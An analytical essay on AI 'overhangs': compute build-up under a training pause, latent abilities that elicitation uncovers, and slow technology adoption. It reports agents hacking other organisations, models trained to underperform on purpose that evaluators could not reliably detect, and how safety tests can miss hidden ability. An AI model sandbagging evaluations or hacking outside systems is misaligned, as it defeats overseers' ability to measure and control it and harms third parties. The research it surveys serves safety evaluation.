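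Others in the debate worried more about long pauses. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warned that capabilities could "jump up almost overnight" once developers were free to use all their computing power, and that a longer pause would make the jump larger. He argued that governments might foresee this and keep extending the pause, or lift it only very slowly. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued instead that countries outside the agreement would catch up, which would put pressure on the others to end the pause abruptly.

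The argument needs four premises:

1. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause.
2. Algorithms keep improving too.
3. When the pause ends, developers can quickly turn both into much more capable models.
4. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress made in steps, by enough to outweigh the time gained.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, disputed all four. On chips, it argued that the largest AI developers are also among the largest customers, so if they stop training bigger models, manufacturers will expect lower sales, spend less on research and build fewer factories. Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells cards for video games, that people would keep running existing models, and that cuts in research spending take years to affect the supply of chips.

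By 2026, running models had become a much bigger business, which strengthens the commenters' case. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment firm Invesco's response to the calls for a slowdown, attributed growth in demand for computing to better models and wider adoption. A slowdown would threaten the first, but Invesco expected demand to keep rising as existing abilities became cheaper. So most of the chip industry's growth would probably continue under a rule that only caps the size of training runs. A rule against building data centres would do much more to stop usable hardware from piling up.

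The contributor expected a pause to slow algorithmic progress by reducing investment and the number of people entering the field. One critic found the drop in entrants implausible unless the pause lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue. Another pointed out that much of the progress in running models efficiently comes from hobbyists working on their own machines. New companies would also have an extra reason to invest, since a cap would let them catch up with the leaders. But if algorithms keep improving under a cap, developers can use most of the gains immediately in models below the limit. Those gains raise capability during the pause, leaving only the gains that need a larger training run for when it ends.

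The third premise is the least certain. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* lists what a larger run needs besides chips, such as software for coordinating them and a concentration of skilled people who have worked on the same problem. Some of these have to be developed in sequence, which may take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. Another participant in the 2023 debate doubted that the price of computing determined the size of the largest run, and asked why nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. Jones's failed forecast supports this doubt, since the companies he named had the money and took years to use it. Barnett's "almost overnight" can't be literally right, because pre-training takes weeks or months.

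An AI Impacts blog post concluded that other technologies had not shown such an overhang. A commenter on the post thought AI might be an exception. The commenter's reasoning was that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop, while progress in AI may depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

The fourth premise depends on what people would learn in the time that the jump removes. Belrose argued that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, needs capable models to study. In her account, researchers had none before GPT-3 and spent their time on theory and philosophical argument. If she is right, the months just before AI becomes dangerous are the most valuable, and a jump would shorten that period. The critic of the overhang argument accepted this for the sake of argument and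 compared durations. If progress without a pause would leave perhaps two years between useful and dangerous models, a pause reduces research time only if developers get through the backlog in well under two years. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause has gained time whatever happens afterwards.

### Three years and one year

A commenter below *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated the jump that could follow a three-year pause. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good at running models as the 3090, so three further generations would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64. If companies' willingness to spend also doubled each year, it would add a factor of 8. The product is about 32,000, which the commenter called a large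 discontinuous change.

This estimate is too high even if one accepts the method. Nvidia had been releasing a new generation of chips about every two years, so three years would bring one and a half generations, or a factor of 8 in hardware. Developers could apply most of the algorithmic gains during the pause, in models below the cap, so these don't belong in the jump. That leaves 8 for hardware and 8 for spending, or 64 in total. By the commenter's own reckoning, this is still a bigger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

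For a one-year pause, it helps to measure the effect in months. Assume, as round numbers for illustration, that without a pause the computing in the largest run quadruples each year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", which grows 12-fold a year. If a pause leaves effective compute at *E* times its starting level after one year, the frontier is behind trend by

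12 × log(12/*E*) ÷ log 12 months.

| During the one-year pause | *E* after a year | Months behind trend |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 0 |
| Run size fixed, algorithms improve as before | 3 | 6.7 |
| Run size fixed, algorithms make half a year's progress | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Run size and algorithms both stand still | 1 | 12 |

Under a cap on size alone, developers therefore lose less than seven months of progress in a year, because better algorithms make up for part of the missing computing power.

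The speed of recovery depends mostly on chips and engineering. Suppose that algorithms improve as usual during the pause and the developer keeps buying chips, so that when the pause ends it has four times as many as a year earlier. It immediately starts a run four times larger, and if training takes three months, the frontier is back on trend three months later. If the developer had instead released a model every four months without a pause, training compute would have grown 1.6-fold from one model to the next, so a fourfold step is a jump, but a modest one.

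If lower demand during the pause meant that its stock of chips only doubled, the developer could reach the same total computation by training for six months instead of three. That would leave it about three months behind where it would have been without the pause. Suppose instead that chips are plentiful but engineers can only double the size of a run each time without too many failures. With a new run every three months, the largest run grows 16-fold a year while the trend grows fourfold. The fourfold shortfall therefore disappears after a year, which is as long as the pause lasted. Progress during that year is unusually fast, but it comes in several steps rather than one jump.

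### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026 two developers did pause some of their training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced new safety measures in August after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the measure as a pause of a few weeks in OpenAI's biggest training run. Anthropic at first said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that by early September it had also stopped some training after its agents hacked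 other organisations.

These pauses were too short for the overhang argument to matter much. If computing in the largest run quadruples each year, a three-week delay postpones growth of about 8%. The argument matters more for the longer slowdown that some have called for. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in an essay.

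That spring, the policy writer Anton Leicht had already used the overhang as an argument against a pause, after the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his post, he counted "minimal compute overhang" among the ways in which AI was going well, and thought a pause would exchange this for something probably worse. The reply argued that the overhang hardly matters, because AI systems that do AI research without people will speed up progress far more than any stock of chips could. Leicht answered that a pause would frighten investors, so AI companies would take heavy losses and some of their computing would go to other uses. This weakens the usual overhang argument, since chips put to other uses wouldn't be available when the pause ended. He feared that others would then look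 for a different route to advanced AI, perhaps out of sight.

By autumn the word was also appearing in arguments that a slowdown would help. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) wrote that models were improving so fast that they had created overhangs, by which he meant problems for the leading companies' businesses, including a "capability overhang". He opposed Amodei's proposal but thought that slowing down would help those companies by reducing their overhangs. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) likewise welcomed a slowdown as time for firms to close the use gap. Thompson and the pause sceptics of 2023 could both be right, because a pause could shrink the stock of unused abilities while the computing available for the next training run grew.

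Larsen and Dean (2026) later proposed, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that AI companies move much of their computing from improving their models to serving customers and safety research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. In the paper's illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

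The delay is short even though the cut is large, because progress depends on the logarithm of computing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same point to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their computing and lose less ground to China than people expect. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly become an advantage in speed as AI improves. On this view, a country with a large stock of computing can slow down and then speed up again if it has to.

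But the same flexibility creates a training overhang. A company that has moved its chips to serving customers could raise research from 19% back to 64% of its computing, more than tripling it, without buying any chips. It would have to give up some paying customers, which is a reason to hesitate, though perhaps a weak one if a rival has already switched back. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments and companies to use it to set up more durable controls. Without such controls, companies could move the chips back as soon as the cap ends.

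## 2020–2025: abilities that models have but nobody has drawn out

A developer can sometimes get much more out of a model without a new training run, because the model already has abilities that nobody has found. GPT-3 made many researchers take this possibility seriously. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in text from the internet, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern found it odd that standard benchmarks gave so little hint of what the model could write, from jokes to mostly working JavaScript tutorials. He also thought bad prompts had lowered its benchmark scores.

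GPT-3's abilities surprised OpenAI's own staff too. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. While training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that the model could speak Italian and write Python, which nobody had expected. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before you discover some abilities, and he worried that a developer could make a model good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

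Anyone who had thought of asking for a website could have found that ability in a minute. Others were harder to find because they depended on how the user asked. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which often greatly improves the answer. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper demonstrating this came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He concludes that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before they release it. Some people say that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had known the trick for a few years before it spread. Others doubt that the idea came from there, and think it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

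### How the term came into use

In 2022 "capability overhang" became a name for abilities that models have but nobody has discovered. Earlier that year, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by researchers at Anthropic including Jack Clark, pointed out that developers can predict quite accurately how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not which particular things it will be able to do.

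Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, used a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by the researcher Jason Wei to argue that there was an overhang. These are abilities, such as arithmetic, college medicine and unscrambling words, that larger models have and smaller ones of the same kind lack. People know about the 137 only because someone built a test for each and ran it. Clark inferred that there must be others that nobody had thought to test for, and that models were "far more capable than we think".

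Emergence and overhang are different things, though. If a small model can't do arithmetic and a large one can, the small one has no hidden ability. Clark's argument depends on the limits of tests, which detect only the abilities they are designed to measure and can miss even those. On a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models scored 50%, no better than guessing, whatever their size. When researchers prompted them to reason step by step, the score rose steeply with size. Anyone who saw only the earlier results would have concluded that the larger models couldn't solve the puzzles.

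That December, soon after the release of ChatGPT, a widely read news article introduced the term to a general audience. It first used Clark's meaning, defining the overhang as skills latent in AI systems that researchers "haven't even begun to investigate yet". It then turned to a different problem, that researchers had been producing new models faster than companies could commercialise them, and next said the bottleneck had "always been accessibility". The main example was a friend of the journalist who had used ChatGPT to write an Excel macro. People already knew that models of this family could write code, so the example shows a use gap. The article also said that access to image generators had been restricted until 2022, so part of the difference was a release gap.

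The meanings are easy to confuse because wide access affects all of them. A million new users will use known abilities, and some of them will stumble on new ones, as the person who tweeted about JavaScript did. But the remedies differ. A company that wants to find undiscovered abilities needs people who will experiment with the model, while a company that wants customers to use known abilities may need only a better product.

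Clark kept to the narrower meaning when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. He attributed its overhang partly to new features, namely image input and the ability to handle much longer documents than earlier models could. He called the applications of the time "the comparatively dumb ones" and expected cleverer uses to emerge over months and years, along with misuses nobody had foreseen.

### An overhang inside the model

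Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, had meanwhile used the term for a different mechanism. They were trying to make concrete the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities abruptly extend to many new areas while the methods that had kept it aligned with its makers' intentions stop working. Among other things, they asked how such a change could be sudden if training is gradual.

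One explanation for sudden gains in performance is that a system may improve steadily at many skills while one missing skill holds back its performance in many areas, until some input makes the existing skills much more effective. Suppose a task has ten steps and the system must get all of them right. If it succeeds 95% of the time on each of nine steps and 5% of the time on the tenth, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. If its success rate on the tenth step rises to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time, although it has become no better at the other nine.

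The chance of completing the task is 0.63 times the chance of getting the tenth step right, so it can rise suddenly only if the skill needed for that step does. Krakovna and colleagues suggested three ways this might happen. The system might come to understand its own situation, including how its developers train and deploy it, and use this in its plans. Someone might find a better way to use low-quality data. Or the system might encounter a situation that, like a good prompt, brings out abilities it had already gained from general training. In this last case the weights don't change, so there would be no opportunity to use alignment methods that work by adjusting them.

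Clark's overhang is people's ignorance, so more testing would shrink it. The one in Krakovna and colleagues' scenario could exist even if people had measured each of the ten skills perfectly, because they might not know that a single input could supply the missing one. Nobody has observed a sharp left turn. Chain-of-thought prompting is a mild example of the mechanism, since without it the models could do many of the steps in a problem but often failed to combine them.

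### Why elicitation raises scores

Developers usually combine several methods of elicitation. The simplest is to change the prompt. In internet text, a question may be followed by a good answer, a bad answer, another question or a joke, so a model trained on that text won't necessarily produce a good answer. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt indicates what kind of text should come next.

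Asking for reasoning works differently, by letting the model do more calculation before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, however hard the question is, so if it answers a long sum at once, all the work must fit into a few tokens. Writing the intermediate results first spreads the work over more tokens, and the model can read its earlier results when it produces the next one.

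Tools handle tasks the model does badly, such as a calculator for multiplication or a search engine for facts. Scaffolding divides a job into parts, runs several copies of the model, stores what they find and has them try again after a failure. A related method has the model write many answers and then picks one, for example the most common. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model does the right thing without elaborate instructions.

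It is hard to compare these methods, because a gain of ten points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a general knowledge test don't mean the same thing. Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed each gain in a common unit, the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They called this the compute-equivalent gain, and in principle one can calculate it in four steps:

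1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *C* and measure its score.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the higher score.
3. Estimate the amount of compute *C′* with which an ordinary model would reach that higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

They relied on published results and ran no experiments. Often they could only set a minimum for the gain, by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. There was no significant gain on translation, although Toolformer's tools included a translation system.

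The estimates vary widely:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | none to more than 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | about 2 to more than 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
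| LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 to more than 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

Fine-tuning was cheap in most cases, but several of the largest gains made the model far more expensive to run. A laboratory testing whether a model can do something dangerous even once can ignore the running cost, but a business that wants to use the ability every day can't.

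Some of the figures are too high to take literally, and Davidson and colleagues themselves found some implausibly high. When they had too little data for a direct comparison, they assumed that each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by a fixed number of points, *b*. An enhancement worth Δ points then has a gain of 10^(Δ/*b*). For LATS on a question-answering test, Δ was 39 and *b* was 15, which gives a gain of about 400. If *b* had been 5, the gain would have been more than 60 million. A huge figure can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or that training larger models hardly helps with that task. The fine-tuning on scientific papers, combined with taking the most common of many answers, had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test by this method.

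The size of these gains also depends on the task and the model. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, shows a gain of more than 3,900 when human raters judge how well it follows them, but its training had optimised for raters' preferences. On many ordinary language tests the gain was zero. Chain-of-thought prompting produced smaller gains when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models. The fivefold gain reported for most enhancements is probably fair for the tasks their inventors chose, but it is a much weaker guide to a model's general ability.

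Solved examples in the prompt help large models a lot but small models hardly at all, and the same is usually true of chain-of-thought prompting. If this pattern holds for later techniques, each new generation of models will have a larger elicitation gap than the one before.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

These results show that elicitation often finds hidden abilities, but not whether it finds all of them, because nobody knows what the model could have done. In 2024 a group of researchers got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained "password-locked" models, which solved problems well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the unlocked model's performance to see how much was still missing.

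Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the ability completely. It could also recover other abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers could only mark the model's answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning often worked, but less reliably. This limitation matters because the most worrying hidden abilities would be those that exceed what people can demonstrate.

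Later experiments hid abilities in ways that were harder to undo. In 2025 researchers built models whose internal signals break down when the models start on the hidden task. Good prompts could still recover the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. In another exercise, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

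Training hid all of these abilities, either shortly after the model had learned them or while it could still demonstrate them with the password. An ability that no one has ever seen may be hidden in a different way. The experiments still show that fine-tuning is a much stronger test than prompting, so an evaluator who tries only prompts can miss an ability that fine-tuning on a few examples would bring back.

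### Reasoning models

The largest gain from post-training came from having models practise reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and a clear experiment on this kind of training. DeepSeek took a model that had only been pre-trained, gave it problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded correct answers without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the model's chains of reasoning grew longer, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

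Chain-of-thought prompting had already shown that models could reason in steps, so some of this ability existed before the reinforcement learning began. The training made the model better at choosing steps and more persistent in checking them. By the earlier test for separating elicitation from creation, the gain counts as elicitation only to the extent that the original model could already reach the good solutions. The higher score alone doesn't show how much of the gain was elicitation.

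Post-training also came to use much more compute. According to a LessWrong commenter, by 2025 xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. Post-training on that scale is in effect a second training run. Users can't reproduce it with a clever prompt, and most outside evaluators can't reproduce it either.

### Whether safety tests miss latent ability

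In the 2025 LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Alfour, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that AI developers were creating an invisible overhang by putting most of their effort into building the next models rather than studying existing ones. Much more work goes into improving the newest model than into finding out what GPT-3 could have done. Alfour contrasted this with an imaginary world in which developers do not start on a new model until they are confident that they have got the most out of the last.

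Alfour's main concern was safety policy. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, when tests show that a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. These policies work only if the tests measure what the model can do. If its latent ability is well above its score, it may have passed the threshold long before anyone notices. Alfour thought that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist, and that nobody could study the problem thoroughly without helping to make models more capable. He also connected the overhang to the debate about a pause, since it might first become obvious when training stopped and researchers went on drawing abilities out of existing models.

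One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had elicited much of the "easy to access" ability, at least on the kinds of tasks that developers train on. Abilities might still be under-elicited on messier tasks, where software can't check the result. As a rough bound, the commenter proposed assuming that better elicitation could make a model do as well on these tasks as on the ones it has trained on. The commenter admitted that it isn't simple to work out exactly how performance transfers, and found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

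Other critics asked what Alfour thought was missing. One had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar codebases, apparently because they were not clever enough, which scaffolding would not fix. Another pointed out that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with minimal scaffolding and 74% with better scaffolding. METR had put a lot of effort into improving the scaffolding for its own tests and, according to the same commenter, gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. This commenter worried more about post-training, because the rise of reasoning models had shown that an overhang existed there and nobody knew how much was left.

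Alfour answered that failing to think of an example proved little. In 2022 few people could have listed the techniques of 2025, and by 2028 people would know much more. He thought people could still gain a lot from spending an hour learning to write better prompts.

One reader suggested asking instead whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. Davidson and colleagues' figures allow a rough answer for the period they covered. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the rate assumed earlier for the one-year pause, a fivefold gain is worth about eight months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 14 months. The commenter who thought the overhang was shrinking similarly guessed that spending very large amounts of compute on running a model might bring forward the abilities of the next 6 to 12 months, at a much higher price. An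 overhang of this size is large enough to matter for a safety threshold. But Davidson and colleagues' gains apply to particular tasks, and developers have since built many of those techniques into their models, so the two estimates can't be added together.

The disagreement was partly about tasks. The critics mostly discussed coding, where developers have spent the most effort because it makes money. Those who thought models were under-elicited pointed to jobs such as operating a web browser or running a small shop. In Project Vend, Anthropic had one of its Claude models manage a shop, and it made many mistakes. The company thought many of them came from inadequate scaffolding, such as insufficiently careful prompts and tools that were hard to use. One commenter estimated that people who run such experiments spend at most a tenth of the effort on scaffolding that Anthropic spends on its coding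 product.

### One model, two scores

A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave an unusually clear example. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems into unfamiliar games, where they have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions and then play efficiently. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that on launch day the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the scaffolding through which the test is run, and 99.9% with a different one. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

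The harnesses differ in what the model can still use when it chooses its next move. A game takes a long series of requests, each giving the current state and asking for an action. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. Reasoning left out of the notes is lost, and the model may have to repeat it. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, it replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

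The adapter gave the better result for less money, costing $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness.

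OpenAI had been arguing for its own set-up since July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that it had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing mathematical problems. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the higher figure in its opening summary and described the benchmark as saturated.

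TNW objected to a widely repeated comparison, which its own first report had also made, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. If OpenAI's tripling started from about the same 7.8%, Sol would score roughly 23% under OpenAI's settings, against Astra's 99.9%. Either way Astra is a large improvement, but much of the apparent leap from 7.8% to 99.9% came from changing the test conditions.

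Which score better represents the model's ability depends on why it is being measured. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The higher figure is more useful to a customer who builds a product on Astra and can use OpenAI's settings, and it is also the better estimate of latent ability. The adapter only stops the model from losing its own work and contains nothing about the games, so there is little reason to credit it with the solutions. The scaffolding given to GPT-5.4-mini in the earlier example was different, because a stronger model had already worked out the structure of the task. One can still object that the adapter depends on OpenAI's own service and that 99.9% describes a whole system, not just the weights.

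The case resembles the bottleneck Krakovna and colleagues described. Astra could evidently work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but losing its reasoning between moves held it back. The result also counts against the view that reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of the abilities that are easy to reach, since two general settings raised the score by 37 points on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. But OpenAI had identified those settings before the launch, so the gap between the two scores was known from the first day.

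### Why a test gives only a lower bound

No test can measure latent ability directly. Write *S*(*e*) for the score that a model achieves with elicitation method *e*. Its latent ability is the highest value of *S*(*e*) over every method that anyone could use within some budget:

latent ability = max *S*(*e*), for all *e* that cost at most *B*.

An evaluator can try only some of these methods, so the best score among those tried is a lower bound on the maximum. Before September 2026, an evaluator with only the Standard harness could truthfully have reported that Astra's ability was at least 62.7%. The evaluator could not have known from that result that the true figure was near 100%.

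The definition has to include the budget *B*, because with an unlimited budget, fine-tuning becomes training a new model, and every model would have the same latent ability. Some of the disagreement on LessWrong was about the budget. One critic of Alfour refused to count abilities that need enormous amounts of compute to run, but a government worried about a hostile state might well want to count them.

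Even the lower bound can be too high if the evaluator ignores chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% with each of 50 prompts, and an evaluator tries each prompt once on a test of 100 questions. The scores will scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will be about 80 by luck alone. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the winning prompt on new questions and reporting that score.

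Any upper bound on a model's latent ability needs an assumption that no test of the model can confirm. The LessWrong commenter's bound assumes that elicitation on messy tasks will never do better than reinforcement learning has done on tasks with checkable answers. That is a reasonable working assumption for the coding ability of a model trained heavily on coding. It is weaker for biology or persuasion, where a model might have picked up unusual abilities from the text it was trained on that no training task has exercised. Another reader objected that current elicitation methods will probably stop working on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually and without visible signs. Evaluators would then see measured ability level off while latent ability kept rising.

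Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers allow for latent abilities with a "safety buffer", applying protective measures at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. Developers can use a buffer without knowing a model's latent abilities, but they have to decide how wide to make it. A developer that chose the width in 2023 based on the known gains from prompting and tools would probably not have allowed for the gains from reinforcement learning over the next two years.

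## 2025: the economics of slow adoption enters the AI debate

A widely known ability can still take years to reach ordinary work. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor based an argument about the future of AI on this delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its main economic effects to take decades, even if models improved quickly. If they are right, a wide gap between what AI can do and how people use it is normal for a young technology and not evidence of a coming jump. They took the idea of slow adoption from economists, who have studied since the 1950s how new techniques spread.

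### What hybrid corn showed

American farmers began buying hybrid corn seed in quantity in the 1930s. The seed, made by crossing inbred lines of corn, yielded about 15 to 20% more than what they had planted before. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) studied the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In Alabama it began to rise more than a decade later than in Iowa and rose half as fast.

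In almost every state the share followed an S-shaped curve, which Griliches summarised with the logistic function:

*P* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)),

where *P* is the share of acreage in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which the share settles, *b* is the speed of the rise, and *a* fixes its date. Under this function the share grows by *bP*(1 − *P*/*K*) a year. Growth is slow at first because few farmers have hybrids for others to copy, and slow at the end because few farmers are left to convert. He used the curve only as a convenient summary, a slightly more sophisticated kind of average.

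The function also has a straight-line form, ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling moves the left side from −2.2 to 2.2, so it takes 4.4/*b* years.

| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | about 1936 | about 1948 |
| Speed *b* | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Ceiling, share of corn acreage | 100% | 80% |

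Alabama reached 90% of its ceiling more than 16 years after Iowa. Only about four of those years were due to its slower climb, and the other twelve were due to its later start.

Farmers weren't to blame for Alabama's twelve-year lag, because most of the apparent slow adoption in the South came from a lack of suitable hybrids. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail where the growing season, insects and plant diseases are different, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to the places with the largest markets for corn seed, and the research stations of the southeastern states produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s. When Griliches checked his starting dates against official yield trials, he found that farmers reached the 10% mark on average about two years after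 hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in their area.

Once suitable seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn depended mainly on profit. A 20% increase in yield is worth 12 bushels an acre on land that yields 60 bushels, but only four on land that yields 20. Yields and the amount of corn per farm explained about two-thirds of the difference in adoption speed between states. Even very profitable seed took time to adopt. In Kansas, hybrid seed returned 300 to 1,000% on its extra cost. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) used data from Iowa to show that almost no farmer planted it on all his corn land in the first year.

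Some farmers never switched to hybrid corn because it wasn't profitable on poorer land. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, it levelled off at between 30 and 60% of the acreage. Anyone who assumed that adoption would eventually reach 100% would have recorded a permanent lag there.

### From first use to full use

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Mansfield examined how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. In his model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors adopt it and as the expected profit rises, and less likely if the investment is large. In the simplest version, if *m* of *n* firms have adopted, each of the others has a *bm*/*n* chance of adopting during the next year. The expected number of new adopters is then *bm*(1 − *m*/*n*), the same equation as for corn. According to Metcalfe,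 in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it typically took five to ten years for half of the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation.

A firm that has started using a new technology may still do most of its work the old way. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, found that all the major American railroads started using diesel locomotives within about 15 years. In a random sample of 30 railroads, going from 10% diesel to 90% took nine years on average. Six railroads needed only three or four years, and three needed 14 or more. A survey asking railroads whether they used diesels would have counted a company with one diesel and 500 steam engines as an adopter.

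The total use of a technique is therefore the share of firms that have started using it multiplied by the average share of their work they do with it. If 60% of firms have started and the average one does 30% of its work with the technique, 18% of the industry's work is done with it (assuming firms of equal size). The two shares don't always move together. Mansfield reported in a later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, that firms that start late tend to replace their old equipment faster than the early ones did.

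Economists who compare countries have found the same split. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. (Their 2008 draft gave 47 years, which is also still cited.) This lag is measured from the invention, long before most people could have bought the technology, to the date a country adopts it, even if few people there use it much. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in when they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how widely they then used them.

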